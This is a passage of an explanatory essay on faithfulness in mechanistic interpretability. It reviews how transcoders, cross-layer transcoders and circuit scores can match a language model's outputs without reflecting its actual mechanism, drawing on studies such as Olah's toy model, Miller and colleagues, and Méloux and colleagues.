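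Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations, each a sparse mixture of 3,200 known features. Three popular types of autoencoder explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the known features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. *SAEBench* treats a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient".

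### What Dunefsky and colleagues measured

Dunefsky and colleagues studied transcoders, which other researchers had proposed but not explored in detail. Their transcoders have the same form as the autoencoder above but imitate an MLP layer. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. They label the first part the "faithfulness loss". To measure faithfulness after training, they replace the MLP with the transcoder, run the whole language model on a large set of texts, and subtract the original model's cross-entropy loss from the new one. They also call this quantity fidelity.

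They wanted transcoders because MLPs make circuits hard to trace. An autoencoder feature before an MLP may affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons. A researcher can measure that effect on one text, and might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. But this would not show whether English surnames activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames always do. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j is

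zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is how active the earlier feature is on this text, dᵢ is the direction it writes to, and eⱼ is the direction the later feature reads from. The part in brackets is the same for every text, so a researcher can calculate it from the transcoders' weights. However, the result applies to the language model only if the transcoders compute their outputs in roughly the way the MLPs do.

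Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, using 3.2 million tokens of web text. At equal sparsity, the transcoders increased the loss as much as the autoencoders did, or less. The researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so the comparison may understate how well autoencoders can perform. They also inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

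Some of their case studies give better evidence than the loss does. In one, they tried to work out what activates a feature in GPT-2 small's layer-8 transcoder without looking at any text. The feature's connections to earlier features suggested a semicolon preceded by a surname and a year, with an opening bracket further back, so they predicted that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The prediction could easily have failed, so the method evidently reveals something about what drives the feature. But the feature is part of the transcoder, and correctly predicting when it activates does not show that the MLP uses anything like it.

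Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to the task of completing sentences like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and others had found that one MLP near the end of GPT-2 small was important for this task. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the MLP's transcoder features or neurons whose activity varied most across 100 such sentences. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the performance than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it raised the scores of all years about equally. The most variable features responded to years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years after it, but the researchers said only that the MLP's computation may approximately happen this way.

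They use the word most clearly in their list of limitations, where they write that transcoders are about as "unfaithful to the model's computations" as autoencoders are, "as measured by the cross-entropy loss". They are describing faithfulness to the model's computations but measuring it with a loss that depends only on the model's outputs.

### Surrogate fidelity for a single layer

This kind of faithfulness is close to fidelity in rule extraction, where a decision tree imitated a whole network. A transcoder is also a simpler model that imitates a more complicated one, but it imitates only a single layer, and the rest of the network stays in place.

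The change in loss is in one respect a weaker test than fidelity. Fidelity measured how well the decision tree's answers matched the network's, while cross-entropy loss measures how well the language model predicts the text. A transcoder can therefore leave the average loss unchanged while making some of the model's predictions better and others worse. For example, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 in one sentence and 0.2 in another, swapping those probabilities doesn't change the average loss. Rule-extraction researchers had separated fidelity from accuracy for this reason.

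Some later papers compare the outputs directly. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measures "replacement model fidelity" partly by how often the model with transcoders and the original model have the same most likely next token, which was 98.7% of the time for the paper's smallest model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the idea to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], using "end-to-end faithfulness" to mean how closely the images match the originals after transcoders replace 32 of the model's MLPs at once. The new images kept the overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which proposes a way to certify "SAE faithfulness", likewise uses a proxy that runs the later layers on reconstructed activations.

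These measures are useful because a circuit built from a transcoder's features can't be a full account of the model if the transcoder gives the wrong outputs. Researchers therefore need to check the outputs before they interpret anything. The measures take little compute, and researchers can apply them to models of any size. But researchers can't use them to show that the transcoder computes its outputs the same way the layer does.

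### Replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic raised this problem in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They built a "replacement model" in which sparse features substitute for all of a language model's MLPs. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, where each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their largest replacement for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts that the original answered correctly but without great confidence.

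To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the remaining errors back in as constants and held the attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement model then matches the original model exactly on that prompt. Because this match is built in, it is not evidence that the two models work alike, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee the same mechanisms. They introduce *mechanistic faithfulness* for the extent to which the two models respond in the same way when researchers perturb their activations.

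In one test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and recorded how other features changed. The replacement model's predictions of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the results. They also disturbed both models in the same way and compared the changes in their internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The changes diverged further over the following layers, more in size than in direction. The researchers concluded that their circuits may be "mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level".

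Some successful tests of this kind are uninformative. When attention is fixed, perturbing one feature will almost certainly have the predicted direct effect on the next, because fixed weights determine that effect. Ameisen and colleagues were therefore interested in indirect effects, such as whether inhibiting feature A changes feature C when A acts on C only through feature B.

### Olah's toy model

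Olah, who had worked on *Circuit Tracing*, wrote a short note on the problem in August 2025. He calls it very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a few minutes of a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim.

Olah worries that a transcoder, unlike an autoencoder, models a computation and can match a layer's outputs by a different method. It may then behave differently from the layer on unfamiliar data, even if its features are interpretable and its errors on familiar data are very small. He adds that each transcoder replaces only one step of the model, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's, but he built a toy example to show that they can still diverge.

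In the example, the original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does this with two ReLU units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each number in the training data is usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same units as the original, so transcoders do not always go wrong. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) adds evidence from a model whose MLP outputs are designed to be sums of a few known vectors. A transcoder's vectors were 52.6% closer to the true ones, by average cosine similarity, than those of an autoencoder trained on the MLP's outputs.

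Olah then added one special input to the training data and repeated it many times. This input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The original model treats it like any other input, using a separate unit for each of the three numbers. But the transcoder learned a new feature that detects p and produces the whole answer at once:

y = p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here p · x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are learned values. For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the feature correctly outputs p. The table compares this feature with the original model on the first three numbers of four inputs.

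| Input | Original model | Memorising feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transcoder still needs other features for ordinary inputs. In Olah's experiment, p made up 5% of the data, and the features for the first three numbers had shifted so that they did not respond to p.

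The transcoder learns this because of the sparsity penalty. The original method needs three active units for p and the memorising feature needs only one, so the transcoder uses two fewer active features each time p appears. If p appears often enough, the lower penalty justifies adding a feature for it. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised.

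A feature like this would be accurate if the original model had memorised p, as language models probably do with some texts. But here the original has no unit for p. Someone who read the transcoder's features as a description of the original would wrongly conclude that the original recognises a special case, and the transcoder's score on the training data would give them no reason to doubt this.

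### Jacobian matching

Olah's suggested remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, raising the first number in the original model raises only the first output. In the example above, raising the first number from 1 to 1.01 makes the memorising feature output 1.01 in all three places. Leaving out the places where p is zero, the two Jacobians are:

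| | Original model | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs at p are identical, but six of the nine entries in the Jacobians differ. Olah therefore adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 in the example. Calculating complete Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random list of numbers and compares the results, which on average gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

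The Jacobian is useful here because two ReLU layers can perform the same computation with different weights, so researchers can't simply compare the weights. The neurons may be in a different order, or one layer may have larger input weights and correspondingly smaller output weights. Neither difference affects the Jacobian. At any input, it is a sum with one term for each active neuron, computed from that neuron's input and output weights, so it also reflects which neurons are active together.

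Olah cautions that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty without adopting the right mechanism, by using barely active features with large weights. He also thinks researchers should not want a perfect match. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain one large pattern for that feature and nine small ones for the others. An explanation of the feature should leave out the small ones.

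Matching the Jacobian also cannot guarantee that two programs take the same steps, however the penalty is implemented. The Jacobian describes how outputs respond to small changes in the input, so matching it is a demanding test of whether outputs agree near each input. Two programs that compute the same smooth function everywhere have the same Jacobian, even if one takes two steps and the other takes twenty. Olah makes his claim about single layers, which leave much less room for different steps.

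Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, have since used the Jacobian to test existing transcoders. Across 13 transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families of language models, they found many features that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron in the original MLP. In the later layers of many of these models, these neuron-like features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In the Gemma model where the researchers compared Jacobians, the neuron-like features accounted for most of the match with the MLP, while the other features matched it poorly. The other features also varied more when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point.

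They also found that a less accurate reconstruction of an MLP's output can preserve the language model's predictions better. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP, about 50 at a time, and trained a simple linear correction to apply to the result. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the language model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders learn in order to reduce their error therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

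These results give reason to doubt many transcoder features, but they don't show that every feature that doesn't resemble a neuron is false. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum over its neurons, so a feature that copies a neuron will tend to match the Jacobian well. A real feature spread across many neurons might match it poorly for the reason Olah gives.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders can misdescribe a model in another way. They produce shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders, which each stand in for a single layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is helpful if the later layers only repeat the same information. But it left out something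 the ordinary transcoders showed, which was that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful if this reinforcement really happens in the language model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the problem in a small network whose mechanism the researchers designed themselves. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1, and it computes

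(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons, one for each way a pair can differ. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 if a = 1 and b = −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It gives 2 − 1 = 1 if both pairs differ and 1 − 1 = 0 if only one does.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. Another four detected cases where a pair does not differ. The transcoder had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. The original network cannot produce the answer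 without its second-layer neuron, but the transcoder's circuit implies that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's results at all. An ordinary transcoder trained on the second layer learned the correct step.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it mainly penalizes activating a feature and increases very little when an active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights joined into one vector. If a feature writes to four layers with weights of length 1 in each, the combined length is only √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total penalty of 4. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer separately, but they had not tested this in their initial work.

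They then looked for signs of the same problem in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while similarly trained ordinary transcoders had about the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits from a cross-layer transcoder attributed most of the output to the first two layers, while circuits from ordinary transcoders spread the contribution fairly evenly across layers.

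The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma recites a standard software licence, where it has to continue "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". With ordinary transcoders, the researchers found that features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features that promote words related to selling. The verb features were active in 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and in none of 20 comparison texts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The researchers could not find a counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

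The intervention is good evidence that the direction these features represent affects the model's choice of verb form. It is less clear which circuit is right overall. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism, and that the model may actually use a lookup table, to which the ordinary transcoders added intermediate steps that don't exist. The toy network proves only that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step, and a lookup table is much easier to learn for 16 inputs than for ordinary language.

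### Is agreement on unfamiliar inputs enough?

In an online discussion of the study, a commenter asked the researchers to find inputs on which the toy network and its cross-layer transcoder give different outputs. Values other than 1 and −1 would be easy to test. The commenter said faithfulness is about whether the two agree on inputs unlike the training data.

One of the researchers liked the proposed test but rejected the definition. He gave the example of two models that multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every input but use different circuits, so he considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching outputs. The commenter replied that he would not argue about definitions, but cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

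The multiplication example illustrates the same point as the two sorting programs. The commenter's position is still reasonable for someone who only wants to predict what a model will do, but it is too narrow for researchers who want to change the model. In the toy network, a researcher who relied on the cross-layer transcoder would expect the second layer to work after the first layer's results were removed, and would be wrong about inputs that the network had seen many times.

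### The link with the NLP definition

Mechanistic researchers had thus restated, from within their own field, the requirement that an explanation use the same mechanism as the model. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in 2020 that many tests assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Olah rejects the same assumption for transcoders, but his text mentions neither their paper nor any other definition of faithfulness from NLP. He introduces the idea with the sorting example and refers to his team's brief discussions of it in recent papers.

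Ameisen and colleagues compare their replacement models to earlier work on causal abstraction and proxy models, in which researchers look for an interpretable model that stays faithful to a black box. They also mention Miller and colleagues' finding that existing faithfulness measures are very sensitive to the details of ablation, so they knew of the circuit score and its problems. Dunefsky and colleagues cite the circuit papers by Wang, Conmy, Hanna, Marks and their colleagues, but not Jacovi and Goldberg. They may therefore have taken the term "faithfulness" from circuit research, though the citations don't prove it.

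By 2025, researchers were already using "faithfulness" to mean either preserved performance or low error, so Olah had a reason to write "mechanistic faithfulness" when he meant faithfulness to the model's mechanism.

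## Does a high circuit score show that the mechanism was found?

Olah's toy transcoder reproduced a layer's outputs by a method the layer did not use. A circuit contains only the model's own components, so a high circuit score is better evidence of mechanism than a high transcoder score. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, write that people often read a circuit as "the mechanism behind that behavior" once it preserves the behaviour under ablation. People who read it this way infer that if a circuit can do a task when everything else is ablated, the intact model uses that circuit to do the task.

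### What the inference assumes

When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, they in effect create a second network with the same weights as the model but different inputs to many of its components. To conclude from similar outputs that the two networks work the same way, researchers must assume that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning, or something close to it. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many NLP tests.

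This assumption can fail even though the circuit and the model share components. Suppose a shop opens on time whenever Ann works alone. On ordinary days, Ben may arrive first and open it. Ann can open the shop alone, but this doesn't show that she opens it when everyone is at work.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, say an ideal circuit should have "mechanism preservation", which they define as performance that matches the original model's. This definition assumes that a circuit that matches the model's performance also preserves its mechanism.

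### What interventions can rule out

The best argument for inferring the mechanism from a high circuit score is that researchers can use interventions to test claims they can't test from the model's ordinary outputs. Suppose one researcher thinks GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with 26 particular attention heads, and another proposes 26 different heads. Both accounts fit every answer the intact model gives. If the researchers ablate everything outside each set, and only the first set still produces the correct name, they have good reason to reject the second. Ablation can rule out a huge number of rival circuits this way.

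The defence is stronger if researchers test the circuit on many inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence that a circuit and a model use similar algorithms. A circuit with ten connections might match the model exactly on one sentence by coincidence, while a larger circuit that is closer to the model overall might be slightly off on that sentence. Agreement across many inputs is much less likely to be a coincidence.

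Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and the other four came from trained models. The researchers compared the trained models' circuits with circuits built from random paths through each model. The circuits for indirect objects and for completing years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which is strong evidence that the high scores were not luck.

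They also devised three stricter tests. *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to each outperform the other on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points. A circuit that does slightly worse on nearly every input fails, even if its average is close to the model's. *Independence* requires that after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. *Minimality* requires each connection in the circuit to matter more than most connections from randomly added paths.

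| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The results on compiled circuits suggest that the tests are reasonable. But passing the equivalence or independence test is limited evidence, because it means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one. The failures on minimality show that a circuit can score well and still contain parts it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the circuit for years, and about 20% from the circuit for indirect objects, with little effect on faithfulness.

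Strangely, when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, knocking out the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement activations come from corrupted inputs.

### One circuit, several scores

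Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much a circuit's score depends on the way researchers ablate the rest of the model. They use "faithful" in both senses on their first page. They introduce mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to provide "faithful low-level explanations of model behaviour", then define faithfulness as the degree to which a circuit captures the full model's performance. They later connect the two senses, saying that they want explanations that reflect the model's underlying reasoning process and that they measure this through fidelity, the similarity between the outputs of the ablated model and the full one. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, so they knew the NLP definition when they chose this measure.

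Miller and colleagues identify six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- what value to substitute
- whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

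They summarised seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues' main case was the circuit for indirect objects, which Wang and colleagues had found to preserve 87% of the model's logit difference. In that test, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and treated each head as part of the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the scores were much higher. When they ablated connections at specific positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the right name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. They found this worrying because this version of the test best fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which described the circuit in terms of connections and positions.

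Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues substituted activations from other sentences instead of averages, or when they ablated at every position. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual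 examples.

Two other circuits gave similar results. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. When the researchers ablated connections, its score was significantly better with averages than with activations from other inputs. The other circuit helps Pythia 2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. If averages replace all its activations, the model is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. It is never right if the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete who always plays a different sport, and the circuit was never right with those replacements either. Miller and colleagues add that this does not refute the original study, which aimed only to find where the model recalls the fact.

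An invented example shows why the choice of value makes such a difference. Suppose a model completes "John gave a drink to" using two heads. A copying head favours "Mary" over "John", and a booster head detects that a name should come next and strengthens the copying head's effect. The logit difference is

c × (1 + s)

where c is the copying head's output and s is the booster's. For this sentence, c = 2 and s = 1. A researcher proposes that the copying head alone is the circuit, and ablates the booster.

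| What happens to the booster | s | Logit difference | Circuit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full model) | 1 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | |
| Replace with its average over similar sentences | 1 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 100% |
| Replace with zero | 0 | 2 × (1 + 0) = 2 | 50% |

Using the average changes nothing because the similar sentences all need a name next too. Both scores are valid, but for different definitions of the task. If the task is only to choose between two names, the copying head performs the whole task, but if it includes working out that a name should come next, the circuit is missing a part. Miller and colleagues give the same advice about the real circuit, recommending zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages to those who take that part as given.

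The same issue explains why Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC, had failed to recover the circuits of two compiled transformers when it ablated with corrupted inputs. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. Its program uses one connection only to carry the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another input leaves this information intact, but replacing them with zeros destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had counted a connection as correct if it mattered under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead counted the connections that matter with corrupted inputs, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly. So even researchers who know the complete program can't say which circuit is correct until they have chosen an ablation.

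### Many circuits for one task

Even if researchers agree on an ablation, several circuits may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 circuits got every answer right.

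They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", but an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its neurons' values.

Méloux and colleagues also tried interventions, which are more relevant to the defence above. They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a group, they ran the network on two inputs, copied the group's values from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

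As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. If a neuron does nothing, a circuit that includes it and one that leaves it out are counted separately. Méloux and colleagues also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network might compute the same thing twice. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they describe different steps, and the intervention test could not distinguish between them.

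Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control a model, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This is reasonable for someone who wants a useful explanation, but it means giving up the claim that a high score identifies how the model works. Méloux and colleagues accept that non-uniqueness might not arise in large language models, but they think anyone who believes this should show why.

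Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2. They used gradient descent to find a small subgraph that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Both chose the right name every time. They also found a subgraph with only three connections, and whichever of the three they excluded, they could still find good alternatives.

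They argue that this differs from the backup heads Wang and colleagues found, which take over when other heads fail. In their view, GPT-2 normally contains many mechanisms for the task. However, they measured each subgraph's accuracy with the rest of the network disabled, so the accuracy figures alone do not show that the intact model uses both. Choosing among some 32,000 connections by gradient descent is also a kind of training, and might assemble a working subgraph from parts that do not normally work together. When they removed the first subgraph, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with the second subgraph.

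Different circuits may also capture parts of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC on five Pythia models that had to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. It extracted 75 circuits for this task, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but circuits from one group also worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups made no reliable difference.

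Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this difference. This makes their main result more convincing, although they did not look for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

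They conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs each time it runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains competing mechanisms. On either view, a researcher who has found one high-scoring circuit should not call it the circuit for the task.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The score might still be useful for choosing between circuits if it ranked better ones above worse ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using four tasks from earlier circuit research and ten from InterpBench, a set of small models whose designers specified the mechanisms. They compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit might do better just by containing more of the model.

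They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. Then they ran it on 100 new prompts and measured how often it chose the same answer as the full model (or, for the task about years, a valid answer). On the new prompts, they always replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher score did worse on the new prompts.

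To test the score separately from the search for circuits, Geng and colleagues made their own candidates by swapping some of a published circuit's connections for others. On the task about years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of these edited circuits when they ablated with activations from other prompts, and 53.4% when they ablated with zeros. They also ran four automated search methods, including ACDC. On the four tasks from earlier research, with the same kind of ablation in both measurements, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. These errors were mostly small, and the circuit with the higher score did one or two percentage points worse on the new prompts on average.

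Some of the errors in the InterpBench models were much larger. In one model, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited version. In those comparisons, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. The known circuit matched 99.89% of the model's answers, so in nearly all of these cases the edited circuit must have scored higher than the real mechanism.

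Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit may score well because it works well with the replacement signals, rather than because it matches the model's normal computation. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals in both circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both the search prompts and new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the places that receive such signals was enough. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets for each pair, and they acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute itself.

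They judge which circuit is better by another form of output agreement under ablation, so most of their results show that two measures of behaviour can disagree. They also say that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism, and their data contain an example. In another InterpBench model, the known circuit gave the model's answer 97.33% of the time on new prompts. Hanna and colleagues' search method produced 30 different circuits of the same size, which averaged 99.79%. At most one of those could be the known circuit, so someone who chose by agreement with the model would probably have picked a wrong one.

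### Comparing circuits

Researchers also use circuits to argue that two models do a task in the same way. Sheng and Fu used transformers that predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to test how reliable such claims are. They generated the proofs from fixed rules with random names, so that differences between circuits would not come from changes in the task.

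Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary transformer with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, and listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit. The overlap was 0.666, where 1 means identical lists. But many heads had tied scores, and the ranking broke ties in numerical order, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. The tie-breaking rule thus determined whether the models appeared to share most of their important heads or almost none. They ask researchers to state how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, and what overlap they would expect by chance.

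The circuits in this study were still informative. Circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components that were missing from the circuits for the individual rules. When Sheng and Fu ablated these components in the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is better evidence about what the components do than a circuit score, because the damage was specific to the proofs that should need them.

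A list of components may also be too coarse to describe a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 2 models, one extraction method gave identical circuits for identifying indirect objects and for Boolean logic. These tasks presumably require different steps, so the list can't fully describe how the model does either. Circuits made of individual neurons hardly overlapped between tasks, except for two closely related tasks.

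### What would close the gap

A high circuit score supports the claim that the circuit's components can produce the model's behaviour on the inputs and under the ablation used in the test. If random circuits score much lower, the high score is also good evidence that the circuit contains parts that matter. It does not show whether the intact model relies on those parts, whether it also uses others, or what steps they carry out.

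Researchers can get better evidence by checking whether a search method recovers a mechanism they already know. *MechRL* does this by measuring how many components of a published circuit its agent finds. It also tests whether ablating the new circuit destroys the behaviour and whether a random circuit of the same size would do as well. But published circuits may be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues found theirs was. Compiled models give a more certain answer, but success on one is evidence about the search method, and researchers still have to assume that the method works as well on a language model that nobody designed.

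Researchers can get more direct evidence by using their account of the mechanism to predict the results of new interventions. In causal scrubbing, they state what each component does and then replace its activation with one that should make no difference if they are right. In Miller and colleagues' example, if a component detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation with one from a different even number should leave the output unchanged. The full method is often impractical because the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers. Passing also wouldn't prove that the account is the only one that fits, since two algorithms passed every swap in Méloux and colleagues' small network.

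Such predictions can still distinguish between explanations that have the same circuit score. Suppose someone proposed that Wang and colleagues' S-Inhibition Heads send only the identity of the repeated name, not its position. The circuit would be the same, so its score would be too. But Wang and colleagues' experiment with altered sentences would rule this out, because reversing the position information had a large effect.

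## Faithfulness claims that other communities would reject

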